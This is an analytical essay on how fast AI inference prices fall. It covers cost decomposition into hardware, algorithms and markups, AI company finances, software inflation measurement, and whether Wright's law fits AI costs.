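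The cost of computation depends on the price of chips and electricity, and on how well providers use them. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, so the chip has less data to move. *Observations about LLM inference pricing*, a forum post, lists Llama 3.3 70B at $0.27 per million tokens on the hosting service Deep Infra, and an 8-bit version at $0.20. Batching handles many customers' requests together, so the chip fetches each parameter from memory once for the whole group. The cost per token also falls when chips are busy more of the time. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and can process 10 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 67 cents when the chip is busy 30% of the time and 33 cents when it is busy 60% of the time.

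The markup is the price divided by the cost of running the model. It falls when competitors arrive, and it drops below one if a provider subsidises its customers. The OECD reports 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, but still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. By Du's concentration index, the market was about as concentrated in early 2023 as one with two equal-sized firms, and in early 2026 as one with five.

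### Separating technology from markups

Researchers mostly have to infer why AI prices fall from the prices themselves. Du attributes about 104% of the fall in cost to productivity and −1% to chips. But the productivity figure is a residual, the part that the measured inputs don't explain, and it can easily include lower markups. Du's separate productivity index can also include them, because it treats price as the input and quality as the output. It shows that the best available technology improved fourfold during 2024, when Du also finds that a price war began, and did not improve during 2025.

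Gundlach and colleagues make a more careful attempt. They repeat their estimate for best-value models using only open-weight models, because competition between hosts should keep those models' prices close to cost. They then divide by the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The third row of the table is the first divided by the second.

| Factor per year | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
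|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Markups and other differences between open and closed models | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (90% interval) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |

On a log scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the price fall on GPQA Diamond and a little under half on the mathematics test. The study prices a whole benchmark run, so "algorithms" (the last row) includes shorter reasoning, smaller models, quantization, batching and higher utilisation.

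The two threefold estimates agree closely, but the figure for algorithms depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model, it drops to 1.9 on mathematics and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The second figure would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. The threefold estimate therefore applies to the best-value open models rather than typical ones.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on the method. In the earlier version, the team compared models of different ages at their mid-2025 prices. All the models ran on current hardware, so the team did not need to divide by a hardware trend. A regression on output or blended prices showed prices falling about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while separate trends for bands of similar scores averaged about 12-fold.

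The hardware step probably contains a small error. It relies on Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which is equivalent to a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would raise the algorithm figure on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5, which is a small change compared with the width of the interval.

### Are open models a good guide to cost?

Hosts' prices seem related to cost. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* finds that a model's size predicts its price on Deep Infra fairly well, with models of about 70 billion parameters costing between $0.20 and $0.36.

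Different hosts charge very different prices for the same open model. Demirer and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these prices was up to 1.7 times their average. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but the delay before the first word and other features had no clear relationship with price. Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest available price, partly to avoid counting a premium for speed.

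The lowest price tends to fall as more hosts enter the market, even if nobody's costs change. In the data that Demirer and colleagues collected, the number of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Some may also have set low prices to attract customers. If markups on open models were falling too, the threefold estimate overstates the contribution of algorithms.

Another difficulty is that some open models are partly copies of closed ones. A developer who distils a closed model benefits from research that somebody else paid for. The saving is still real, since a small model that gives equally good answers is cheaper to run wherever it came from. But the trend among open models may depend on closed laboratories continuing to produce better models to copy.

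A copy may also match the original on tests but not in use. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same scores, a figure that Demirer and colleagues repeat in a 2026 article. Yet open models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens used on OpenRouter in December 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens, at an average of six times the price. Customers may be paying for abilities that benchmarks miss, or for privacy, support and a familiar name. A constant quality gap wouldn't affect the estimated price trend, but a widening one would make open models seem to get cheaper faster than they did.

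Finally, closed laboratories may keep efficient techniques secret. The 2.5-fold difference on mathematics would then be partly due to technology, and the threefold estimate would be too low for the industry's leaders. However, the size of this difference is very uncertain, because the intervals for open models and for all models overlap on both tests.

### Evidence from model size and energy

Model size provides a check that doesn't depend on prices. Appenzeller's thousandfold price fall between 2021 and 2024 started with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and ended with Llama 3.2 3B, which has about 3 billion. The later model was nearly 60 times smaller, or 3.9 times smaller each year. Cheaper computation and lower markups would have to account for the remaining 17-fold fall. This comparison covers only one pair of models, at a score that is now very easy to reach.

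Measurements of energy use suggest slower progress. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of AI on local devices by Saad-Falcon and others, found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as similar to their own threefold estimate, but theirs is for a single year. The energy gain is about 1.8-fold a year, which is much closer to the 1.7-fold annual fall in cost they found for the lowest-scoring models.

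One check is above the threefold estimate and the other is below it. A range of roughly twofold to fourfold a year for algorithms seems reasonable, though the steepest price falls for new scores are well above that range.

### Do prices cover the cost of serving customers?

If companies are selling tokens at a loss, some of the fall in prices is a subsidy that could end. List prices can't show whether this is happening. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in only 0.9% of the weekly observations that Demirer and colleagues collected, compared with 10.5% for open models. If better software makes a closed model cheaper to run while its list price stays the same, its margin grows.

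Different customers also pay different prices for the same tokens. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* explains that the efficient price of a token equals the cost of processing one more, but that profit-maximizing firms will usually charge heavy users a lower average price. On a flat monthly plan, occasional users pay far more than it costs to serve them, while subscribers who reach the plan's limits may pay less.

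Company accounts look more promising, but they are easy to misread. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI reported $13.07 billion in revenue, $34 billion in costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion for 2025. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned, but this doesn't mean it sold tokens for less than half of what they cost to produce. The costs include research and training new models, which OpenAI would pay for even if customers bought no tokens.

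A hypothetical company has $10 billion in revenue from selling tokens and spends $4 billion on serving customers, so its tokens sell for two and a half times their serving cost. It also spends $12 billion on research and training and $3 billion on everything else, which leaves an operating loss of $9 billion. If it stopped selling tokens, it would save $4 billion but lose $10 billion in revenue, and its loss would grow to $15 billion.

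Anthropic's accounts provide a rough test of whether this holds for a real company. In early 2025, the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, including training, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. Sacra, a company-research site, estimates $1.72 for the third quarter but warns that this figure does not establish a gross margin.

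It does set a limit, however. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, including training. The computing used to serve customers can't have cost more than that, so on average Anthropic charged customers more than it spent on that computing. The early 2025 figure is less informative, because training alone could explain why spending exceeded revenue.

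Some products can still lose money even when the average is profitable. Selling through other companies' marketplaces also adds costs. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that its filing doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them.

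Profits can also swing for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter, its revenue grew by 144% and its computing costs by 64%, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and recorded a loss of $567 million. That loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion from selling the same tokens at the same prices.

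Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to publish the number of tokens they process, their revenue and cost per token, and how much of their contracted capacity is in use. To show that a company sells below cost, outsiders would also need serving costs separated from training costs and broken down by product. The cost of a token also depends on spare capacity. One more token costs little beyond electricity when chips would otherwise be idle, but when the chips are fully used, selling a token cheaply means giving up a sale to another customer who might have paid more.

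Over a longer period, closed developers need to charge more than serving cost to pay for training, unless investors or other businesses fund their research. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, describes Anthropic's task as filling its committed capacity at prices that cover its costs, while also funding new models.

### Which savings can be repeated?

A company that charges five times its serving cost can cut its price by 80% before it has to lower its costs to avoid a loss. If the whole 90% price gap between open and closed models were markup, closed models would be selling for ten times their cost, and competition that cut prices 2.5-fold a year would remove that markup in about two and a half years. After that, the price of a given mathematics score would fall 4.7-fold a year instead of 11.7-fold.

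Roodman and Bye suggest, though, that new capabilities bring new markups. An average over many scores can therefore include falling markups every year, even though the markup on any one score can disappear only once.

Several technical savings also have limits. A provider that doubles its utilisation from 30% to 60% cannot double it again. Quantization from 16 bits to 8 to 4 leaves few further halvings. Another eighteenfold reduction in DeepSeek's active parameters would leave only about 2 billion. At Luna's current output price of $1.20 per million tokens, the 40 cents it costs to answer a thousand GPQA Diamond questions buys at most about 330 output tokens per question, so shortening the reasoning further could not produce another 725-fold saving.

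Better chips and better training methods are the most likely sources of repeated savings. Chips have improved for decades, although their prices don't always fall. Developers have also kept finding ways to get the same score from a smaller model, but the cost of reaching the lowest GPQA Diamond scores has fallen slowly, which suggests that this progress slows for older capabilities.

One-time savings can look like a steady trend if new inventions arrive often enough. In the earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future savings could come from models that generate many tokens in parallel, or from designs in which the work per new token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Their price data can't be used to predict when either will be ready for wide use.

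## Why do the estimates disagree, and which should be used for what?

Roodman finds that the cost of a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, while Zhu finds that the price of a token at constant capability falls 1.7-fold. The annual log rates of decline are 2.54 and 0.51, a gap of 2.03. The two studies differ in which models they count, what they price, how they treat reasoning settings, which scores they follow and which years they cover.

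### The cheapest route and the whole market

Roodman's method follows the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's regression uses every listing, including models that nobody has much reason to buy. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed capability level, which shows how much this difference affects the estimates.

| Measure | Log rate | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
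| Zhu, whole market | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, cheapest model above the January 2025 median | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| Zhu, cheapest model above the January 2025 75th percentile | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Roodman and Bye, scores first reached two years earlier | 1.54 | 4.7 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 2.54 | 12.7 |

Following the cheapest model closes about a sixth of the gap at the higher level of capability and none of it at the lower one. The 0.84 figure is imprecise, ranging from 0.22 to 1.45 across Zhu's random draws of capability, but even 1.45 would leave more than half of the gap.

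These prices fell surprisingly slowly, given that the number of models above the higher level rose from about 7 to 258. One likely reason is that capable models were already cheap per token at the start. Phi 4, for example, cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024.

### Tokens, questions and reasoning settings

Roodman measures price per question rather than per token, so shorter answers lower the measured price. Shorter answers alone would explain the rest of the gap only if the number of tokens needed for a given score fell about 5.5-fold a year (using the 0.84) or 8-fold a year (using the 0.46).

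GPT-5.6 Luna's low cost on GPQA Diamond suggests that savings that large do happen, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that newer models often generate more text. We can't resolve this with Zhu's data, because they include only 54 of the 578 monthly observations on Roodman's cost frontier.

Reasoning settings probably add to the gap. Roodman counts each setting as a separate way to reach a score, so a buyer saves money when a low setting is enough to reach it. Zhu's index gives all of a model's settings the same token price and divides the model's weight among them. A low setting uses fewer tokens, but the token price doesn't reflect that saving. Low settings also tend to score worse at the same token price, which flattens the estimated relation between price and capability and slows the measured decline.

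### Scores and years

Roodman's average includes scores that models have only just reached, and the cost of achieving those scores falls fastest. Several models had already passed Zhu's capability levels in January 2025, so Zhu's lowest-price series probably miss much of that early drop. The 4.7-fold annual fall for two-year-old scores may be a fairer comparison. If so, token use would only have to halve each year to make up the difference from 0.84, which is believable. This calculation is rough because nobody has matched the ages of the scores in the two studies.

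The range of tests also affects the estimates. A cheap model that does well on only one of Roodman's five benchmarks can set the price for that benchmark. A model that is good only at mathematics is less likely to reach the required score on Zhu's scale, which combines 64 benchmarks.

The versions of Zhu's index that include 2024 fall more slowly than the main one, which widens the disagreement between the estimates. The end date may matter more, because Luna and the sharp fall in FrontierMath costs both came in mid-2026, just as Zhu's series ends.

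None of these explanations accounts for Zhu's check on 56 models with usage data. Zhu priced tokens and did not look for the cheapest route, yet found log rates of decline of 1.94 and 3.07, on either side of Roodman's 2.54. The average model in this group rose in price by 0.24 in logs over the year, so the whole decline came from new models. It is unclear why this group's prices fell so much faster than the market's.

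Both studies have released their data, so one could test this directly by calculating the cost of Roodman's cheapest routes per token as well as per question, over Zhu's eighteen months. Without that calculation, we cannot reliably tell how much of the gap is due to shorter answers, how much to newer scores and how much to different samples.

### Is AI getting cheaper faster than any earlier technology?

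Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These can't be ratios of annual factors, because dividing AI's factor of 13 by 54 gives less than one, which would mean electricity was getting more expensive. They are probably ratios of log rates. If so, the other technologies' rates are as follows.

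| Technology | Multiple | Implied log rate | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing, to 2001 | 6 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

The early end dates make the older technologies' progress look faster. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, but that tenfold growth had recently been taking 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) finds the same slow pace and no sign of further slowing after 2011. Compared with that slower pace, AI's log rate would be 11 to 18 times as fast, rather than six. Similarly, the electricity estimate stops at 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, when a long decline in electricity's real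 price ended.

The cost of DNA sequencing has fallen at a rate closer to AI's than the ranking suggests. Sequencing a human genome cost $8.9 million in July 2007 and $10,500 four years later, according to official figures quoted in the blog post *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*. That is an 850-fold fall, or a log rate of 1.69 per year. AI's average rate is only 1.5 times as fast, and its rate for two-year-old scores is slower than sequencing's. The detailed AI data cover about three years early in the technology's commercial life, so comparing them with other technologies' fastest years seems fairer than comparing them with long-run averages.

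The series also adjust for quality in different ways. Our World in Data describes a DNA series that gives the inflation-adjusted cost of a human-size genome, which is a well-defined product, as is a kilowatt-hour of electricity. But a battery's price per kilowatt-hour of capacity does not account for improvements in lifespan or weight. Computing costs per operation leave out better algorithms, which solve the same problem with fewer operations. The AI series combines the effects of cheaper chips, better algorithms, shorter answers and lower markups. A comparable computing series would track the cost of solving a fixed problem with each year's best software, which would have fallen faster than the cost of an operation.

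AI's rank also depends on whether we use lowest or typical prices. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't measure an average price, as TechSpot notes. If we use Zhu's whole-market rate of 0.51 instead, AI falls behind DNA sequencing and is only slightly ahead of computing. AI's first place is therefore fairly secure for the cheapest way to reach a recent benchmark score, but not for the market as a whole. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to how AI's price compares with that of other technologies.

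### The debate over official software prices

The Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, has a category for computer software. The price data for that category come from a matched-model series with no quality adjustment. The series fell about 5% a year for 25 years, then rose about 20% in the four months from November 2025 to March 2026, an annualised rate of 73%.

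Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, calculate that this added 0.66 percentage points to an annualised core inflation rate of 4.4%, although software makes up only 1.2% of the core index. Over twelve months, the effect was only about 0.1 percentage points.

They suspect part of the rise is measurement error. A matched-model index can capture quality improvements when sellers discount old versions, but software subscriptions improve continuously and leave no old version to discount. A company may also raise a flat subscription price because customers are using its AI features more, and the index counts this as inflation even though customers are getting more.

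To estimate the missing quality, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 benchmark results and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the four months. They then assumed that a quarter of this carried over to consumer software, which is a quality gain of about 10%, or 32.6% annualised. Software prices had risen 74.3% by their estimate, so the adjusted rise is

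1.743 / 1.326 − 1 = 31%.

The rise would be under 2% if half of the improvement carried over, but there would be a 36% fall if all of it did. The result depends almost entirely on this share, which is assumed, not measured.

The 39.4% is also hard to interpret. A model that goes from 10% to 20% on a test has improved its score by 100%, while one that goes from 80% to 90% has improved its score by only 12.5%, even though it now makes half as many errors. Bontadini and colleagues' method of dividing prices by scores has a similar weakness.

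A second adjustment in the note looks wrong. The consumer price series includes flash drives and blank discs but the PCE category does not, so Barbarino and colleagues subtract these products' contribution and reduce the 73% rise to 52%. But the 52% is only software's contribution at a 70% weight. Without the other products, software should have the full weight, and the rise should be the 74.3% they estimate for software. On their own figures, removing flash drives and discs barely changes the rise, so any large correction has to come from adjusting for quality.

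Makridis and Brynjolfsson support quality adjustment more generally in Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026). They argue that official price indices for software are too coarse or slow to capture AI features that companies add at no extra charge, and they propose experimental indices that use benchmark scores or reliability data. Zhu agrees that this is feasible with public data, but warns that the result depends on choices the statistical agency would have to publish.

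The choice of index greatly affects measured output. If spending on AI doubles in a year, real output grows 2.1-fold when deflated by Zhu's matched-model index, 3.3-fold with Zhu's hedonic index, and about 25-fold with Roodman's rate. Conversable Economist (2026) discusses an estimate like Roodman's, in which quality-adjusted AI grows about twentyfold a year. Such a figure is too high for national accounts unless most buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, and the continued heavy use of expensive closed models suggests that they don't.

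Publishing an experimental index alongside the official one seems the best option for now. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026), which covers planned changes to US inflation data, cites the software note. A quality adjustment that lowers reported inflation will need to be easy for outsiders to check.

### Proposals for better measurement

Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the cost of running a benchmark along with the score. This would take little work, since evaluators already have the bill, and it would let researchers calculate the cost per question directly instead of reconstructing it from archived prices.

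A single score and cost can't adequately describe a reasoning model, because its score depends on how much the user spends. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) describes how models do better when given more computation, while any fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. A chart of score against spending for each model would show both trends. If last year's best model scored 60% for $1, and this year's scores 60% for 10 cents and 80% for $1, a buyer could see both the saving and the improvement.

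For a price index of completed tasks, Zhu recommends measuring each model's token use every month instead of once.

Spending weights and transaction prices are harder to get, because only the companies have them. EIG (2026) calls for standardised usage data from large AI laboratories and more data-sharing agreements with statistical agencies. The Brookings proposal would convert usage of different models into "normalized token equivalents", with technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That would help measure adoption, but a price index also requires data on how much customers spent on each model and what discounts they got. A token count could show AI use falling when customers switch to a model that does the same work in fewer tokens. Companies might be willing to disclose their discounts to agencies in confidence.

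The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) has announced experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy, covering activities such as data-centre construction and algorithm development. The bureau will still need a price index to turn spending on AI services into real output. Zhu recommends that any such index come with a range of results from different capability scales and treatments of error.

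Better data would narrow the range of estimates, but people with different questions would still need different measures.

| Question | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| What will my current model cost next year? | List price of that model, or a matched-model index |
| How soon will a new ability become cheap? | Threshold method, priced per question, with separate rates for new and old scores |
| How much has real output of AI services grown? | Hedonic index with spending weights, published as a range |
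| Should AI do this job? | Cost per completed task, including checking, from a trial on the buyer's own work |
| What does the best available performance cost? | Chart of score against spending for current frontier models |

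## What does Wright's law say, and does it apply to AI?

Wright's law is the pattern that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Investors have used it to forecast the cost of AI. But nobody has settled what counts as a unit of AI output, and different choices give very different learning rates (the percentage fall per doubling) from the same prices.

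### Wright's aeroplanes

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In a 1936 paper, he plotted the cost of building each aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line, which means that

c = a × X⁻ᵇ

where c is the cost of a unit, X is the number made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Engineers still plan with this formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets and lasers for future fusion plants.

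Suppose the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of labour and b is 0.322, which gives a learning rate of 20%. The second aeroplane takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the hundredth about 22,700. The factory has to build another hundred to cut the labour per aeroplane by a further 20%.

Wright thought costs fell because workers became more skilled and were interrupted by fewer changes, because set-up time was spread over more aircraft, and because better tools let less skilled people do the work. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* points out that Adam Smith gave almost the same reasons for the efficiency of large pin factories, so the curve may partly reflect the scale of production. Wright may also have had little choice about what to plot, since aircraft took so long to build that monthly output was hard to measure, and one of his series had fewer than 40 aircraft. According to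 Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012), Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright's law originally described improvements in how one fixed design was manufactured. Later authors extended it to whole industries whose products kept changing.

### Why output and time are hard to tell apart

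The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. In 1979, Sahal showed that the two laws look the same when output grows exponentially. If cost falls at a log rate of m a year and cumulative output grows at a log rate of g a year, cost follows Wright's law exactly, with b = m/g.

For example, suppose a product's cost falls 20% a year and its cumulative output doubles every two years. Over each doubling, the cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its earlier level. A plot of cost against cumulative output on logarithmic axes will be a straight line with a learning rate of 36%, even if production has no effect on cost.

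The laws' predictions differ only when the growth rate of output changes. If cumulative output started to double every year, Wright's law would predict a 36% annual fall in cost, and Moore's law would still predict 20%.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data, predicted the later costs and measured the errors. They also tested Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual output, and three variants that add a time lag or combine two laws.

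Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, which suggests that past production carries some information that current production doesn't. A law that combined output and time fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws.

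Wright's law also had an advantage in this test because its cost predictions used the cumulative output that actually occurred. A real forecaster would have to predict output as well.

The data confirmed Sahal's argument. Cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of b were close to m/g. Nagy and colleagues therefore had too few cases of irregular growth to tell the two laws apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two laws' predictions were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

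### Does producing more lower the cost?

Governments sometimes subsidise a young industry in the hope that more production will make its products cheaper. This works only if higher output lowers costs. The correlation between output and cost could also arise because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

The economist William Nordhaus used a simple model to show how misleading this can be. In the model, cost depends on time and experience, and demand depends on price. Suppose research elsewhere lowers a product's cost at a log rate of 0.10 a year, and the maker learns nothing from production. Demand grows by 0.05 a year on its own and by another 0.10 because the price is falling. Output then grows at a log rate of 0.15, so an analyst would estimate b as 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and report a learning rate of 37% when the true rate is zero.

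Adding a time trend to the regression should in principle separate the two effects, but time and the logarithm of cumulative output usually rise together so closely that the estimates become unstable.

### Evidence from wartime production

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, addressed both problems by using data on American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, so demand depended little on price. Output also rose quickly, levelled off and then fell, which made the effect of experience easier to distinguish from the effect of time.

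Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, as Wright's law predicts but a law based on current output does not.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The learning rates in the table follow from their coefficients.

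| Data | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of cost fall due to time | Share left for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% | 46% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and a general time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Their study is probably the best evidence that producing more can lower cost, but the equal split is rough. The evidence for an effect of experience is strongest for labour hours, which leave out the cost of the extra machinery that factories installed during the war. In the contract data, the effect disappears when each branch has its own time trend. The researchers also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before the war, and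 other plausible estimates would raise the share due to time to as much as 70%.

The study also can't show how experience lowered costs, because "experience" in its regressions includes anything that grew with production, such as research on a particular product. Most of the products had nearly fixed designs, so the results may not apply to industries that improve by replacing their products.

The B-17 bomber is weaker evidence for Wright's law. Mishina studied Boeing's main factory in Seattle, where the labour for each airframe fell from about 142,800 hours in September 1941 to 15,300 in August 1944. A simple fit gives a learning rate of 27.9%. But when Boeing cut production later in 1944, labour per airframe rose to about 21,400 hours by December, although cumulative output was still growing. Mishina concluded that cumulative output had not caused the savings. Lafond and colleagues accept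 that finding for the B-17 but say it does not hold across their data.

### What counts as cumulative output for AI?

To apply Wright's law to AI, a forecaster has to choose a price series and a measure of output. If the price of a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, as in Roodman's study, and cumulative output grows tenfold a year, output doubles 3.32 times a year. The price then falls by a factor of 13^(1/3.32), or 2.16, with each doubling, which is a learning rate of 54%. If cumulative output grows only fourfold a year, it doubles twice a year, and the learning rate is 72%.

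Tokens served are the closest equivalent to aeroplanes built. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. If use grew smoothly between those dates, the cumulative total rose 12- or 13-fold in the second year. It grew faster than monthly use, which rose 7-fold, because monthly use had surged the year before and the cumulative total lagged behind.

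However, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such token counts mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of useful work. If a model begins to reason for longer, the count rises even if the model answers no more questions.

Computing power is easier to compare across companies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. A separate Epoch AI index shows that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Spending could also be used, although it measures input rather than output. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing 4-fold a year.

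The table shows the learning rate each measure implies, using Roodman's 13-fold annual fall and Zhu's much slower log rate of 0.51. For every measure except Google's tokens, it assumes that the cumulative total grows as fast as the annual figure. The row for models trained is an invented case.

| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Learning rate, Roodman's price | Learning rate, Zhu's price |
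|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained, if the total doubled yearly | 2-fold | 92% | 40% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 86% | 32% |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 72% | 23% |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 69% | 21% |
| Computation used to train frontier models | 5-fold | 67% | 20% |
| Tokens processed by Google | 12-fold to 13-fold | about 50% | 13% |

An analyst could use this table to argue either that AI learns at about the same rate as Wright's aircraft factories or that it learns several times faster than any of the wartime industries. Counting physical units would give yet another rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in one quarter, the number of Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped rose about 65%, while their total computing power doubled.

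In Wright's data, cost and output referred to the same aeroplanes. The matching measure for AI would be the number of tasks ever completed at a given level of quality, which nobody records. When a model first reaches a benchmark score, that number is tiny, so it can double many times in a few months. Under Wright's law, cost would then fall steeply at first and more slowly later, which is the pattern Roodman found in the price data. Shrinking markups would produce a similar pattern, so this is only weak evidence that Wright's law applies to AI.

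### Published attempts to fit the law

The most detailed published fit of Wright's law covers AI chips, not AI models. *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (Downing, 2022), written for the investment company ARK Invest, compares five generations of Nvidia chips released between 2014 and 2022. It divides each chip's estimated cost, including three years of power and cooling, by its performance relative to the first chip. The cost per unit of performance fell from $11,408 to $59, or 48% a year. Downing estimates that it fell 37.5% with each doubling of the cumulative units of performance produced, and concludes that this corroborates Wright's law.

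Five data points from one company are weak evidence, and the choice of unit makes a good fit almost inevitable. A chip from 2022 counts as 587 times as much output as one from 2014. A better chip therefore both raises measured output and lowers measured cost per unit, even if Nvidia makes no more chips.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose that Nvidia had sold the same number of each of the five chips. Cumulative output would still have grown to 641 times the first generation's output. Fitting Wright's law to those figures and Downing's costs gives a learning rate of about 43% and explains 99% of the variation in log cost, even though the number of chips produced never rose from one generation to the next.

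Downing also predicts that the $11,000 cost will fall to 5 cents by 2030. Starting from $59 in 2022, that would mean a fall of about 59% a year, faster than the 48% in the data. At a learning rate of 37.5%, it would take about 15 more doublings of cumulative output, which would have to grow nearly fourfold every year. The forecast depends mostly on this assumption about output.

More recent data suggest a slower decline. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, which is a 33% annual fall in cost. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, this gives a learning rate of about 26%. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI uses the price of the chips alone and weights it by spending.

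The timing of the gains also fits Wright's law poorly. Sales of computing power grew about 6-fold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year after that, so the law would predict that costs fell fastest early on. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Improvements that arrive with each new generation are too uneven for a few years of data to show whether the law holds, but they look more like the results of design work than of production experience.

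ARK's Cathie Wood has made a newer claim that covers hardware and software together. On a panel recorded in Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), she said that AI costs fall 54% per cumulative doubling of a metric she described as data per unit of computing power. This figure matches the 54% calculated above for tenfold growth only by coincidence. Without a clearer definition of the metric, outsiders cannot check the figure or compare it with a price that customers pay.

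Most other studies of AI prices avoid the problem by relating prices to time rather than output. Du, for example, fits token prices to the date and finds that prices for mid-priced models halve every 1.55 years. Gundlach and colleagues also use time in their regressions, so neither study tests whether output lowers cost.

Wright's law is easy to confuse with AI "scaling laws", which have a similar mathematical form. A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as its developer trains it with more data or computation. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares this to Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft". The comparison is about how performance improves with training, so it doesn't show how the cost of serving customers changes as a company sells more tokens.

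### Why research and copying fit the law poorly

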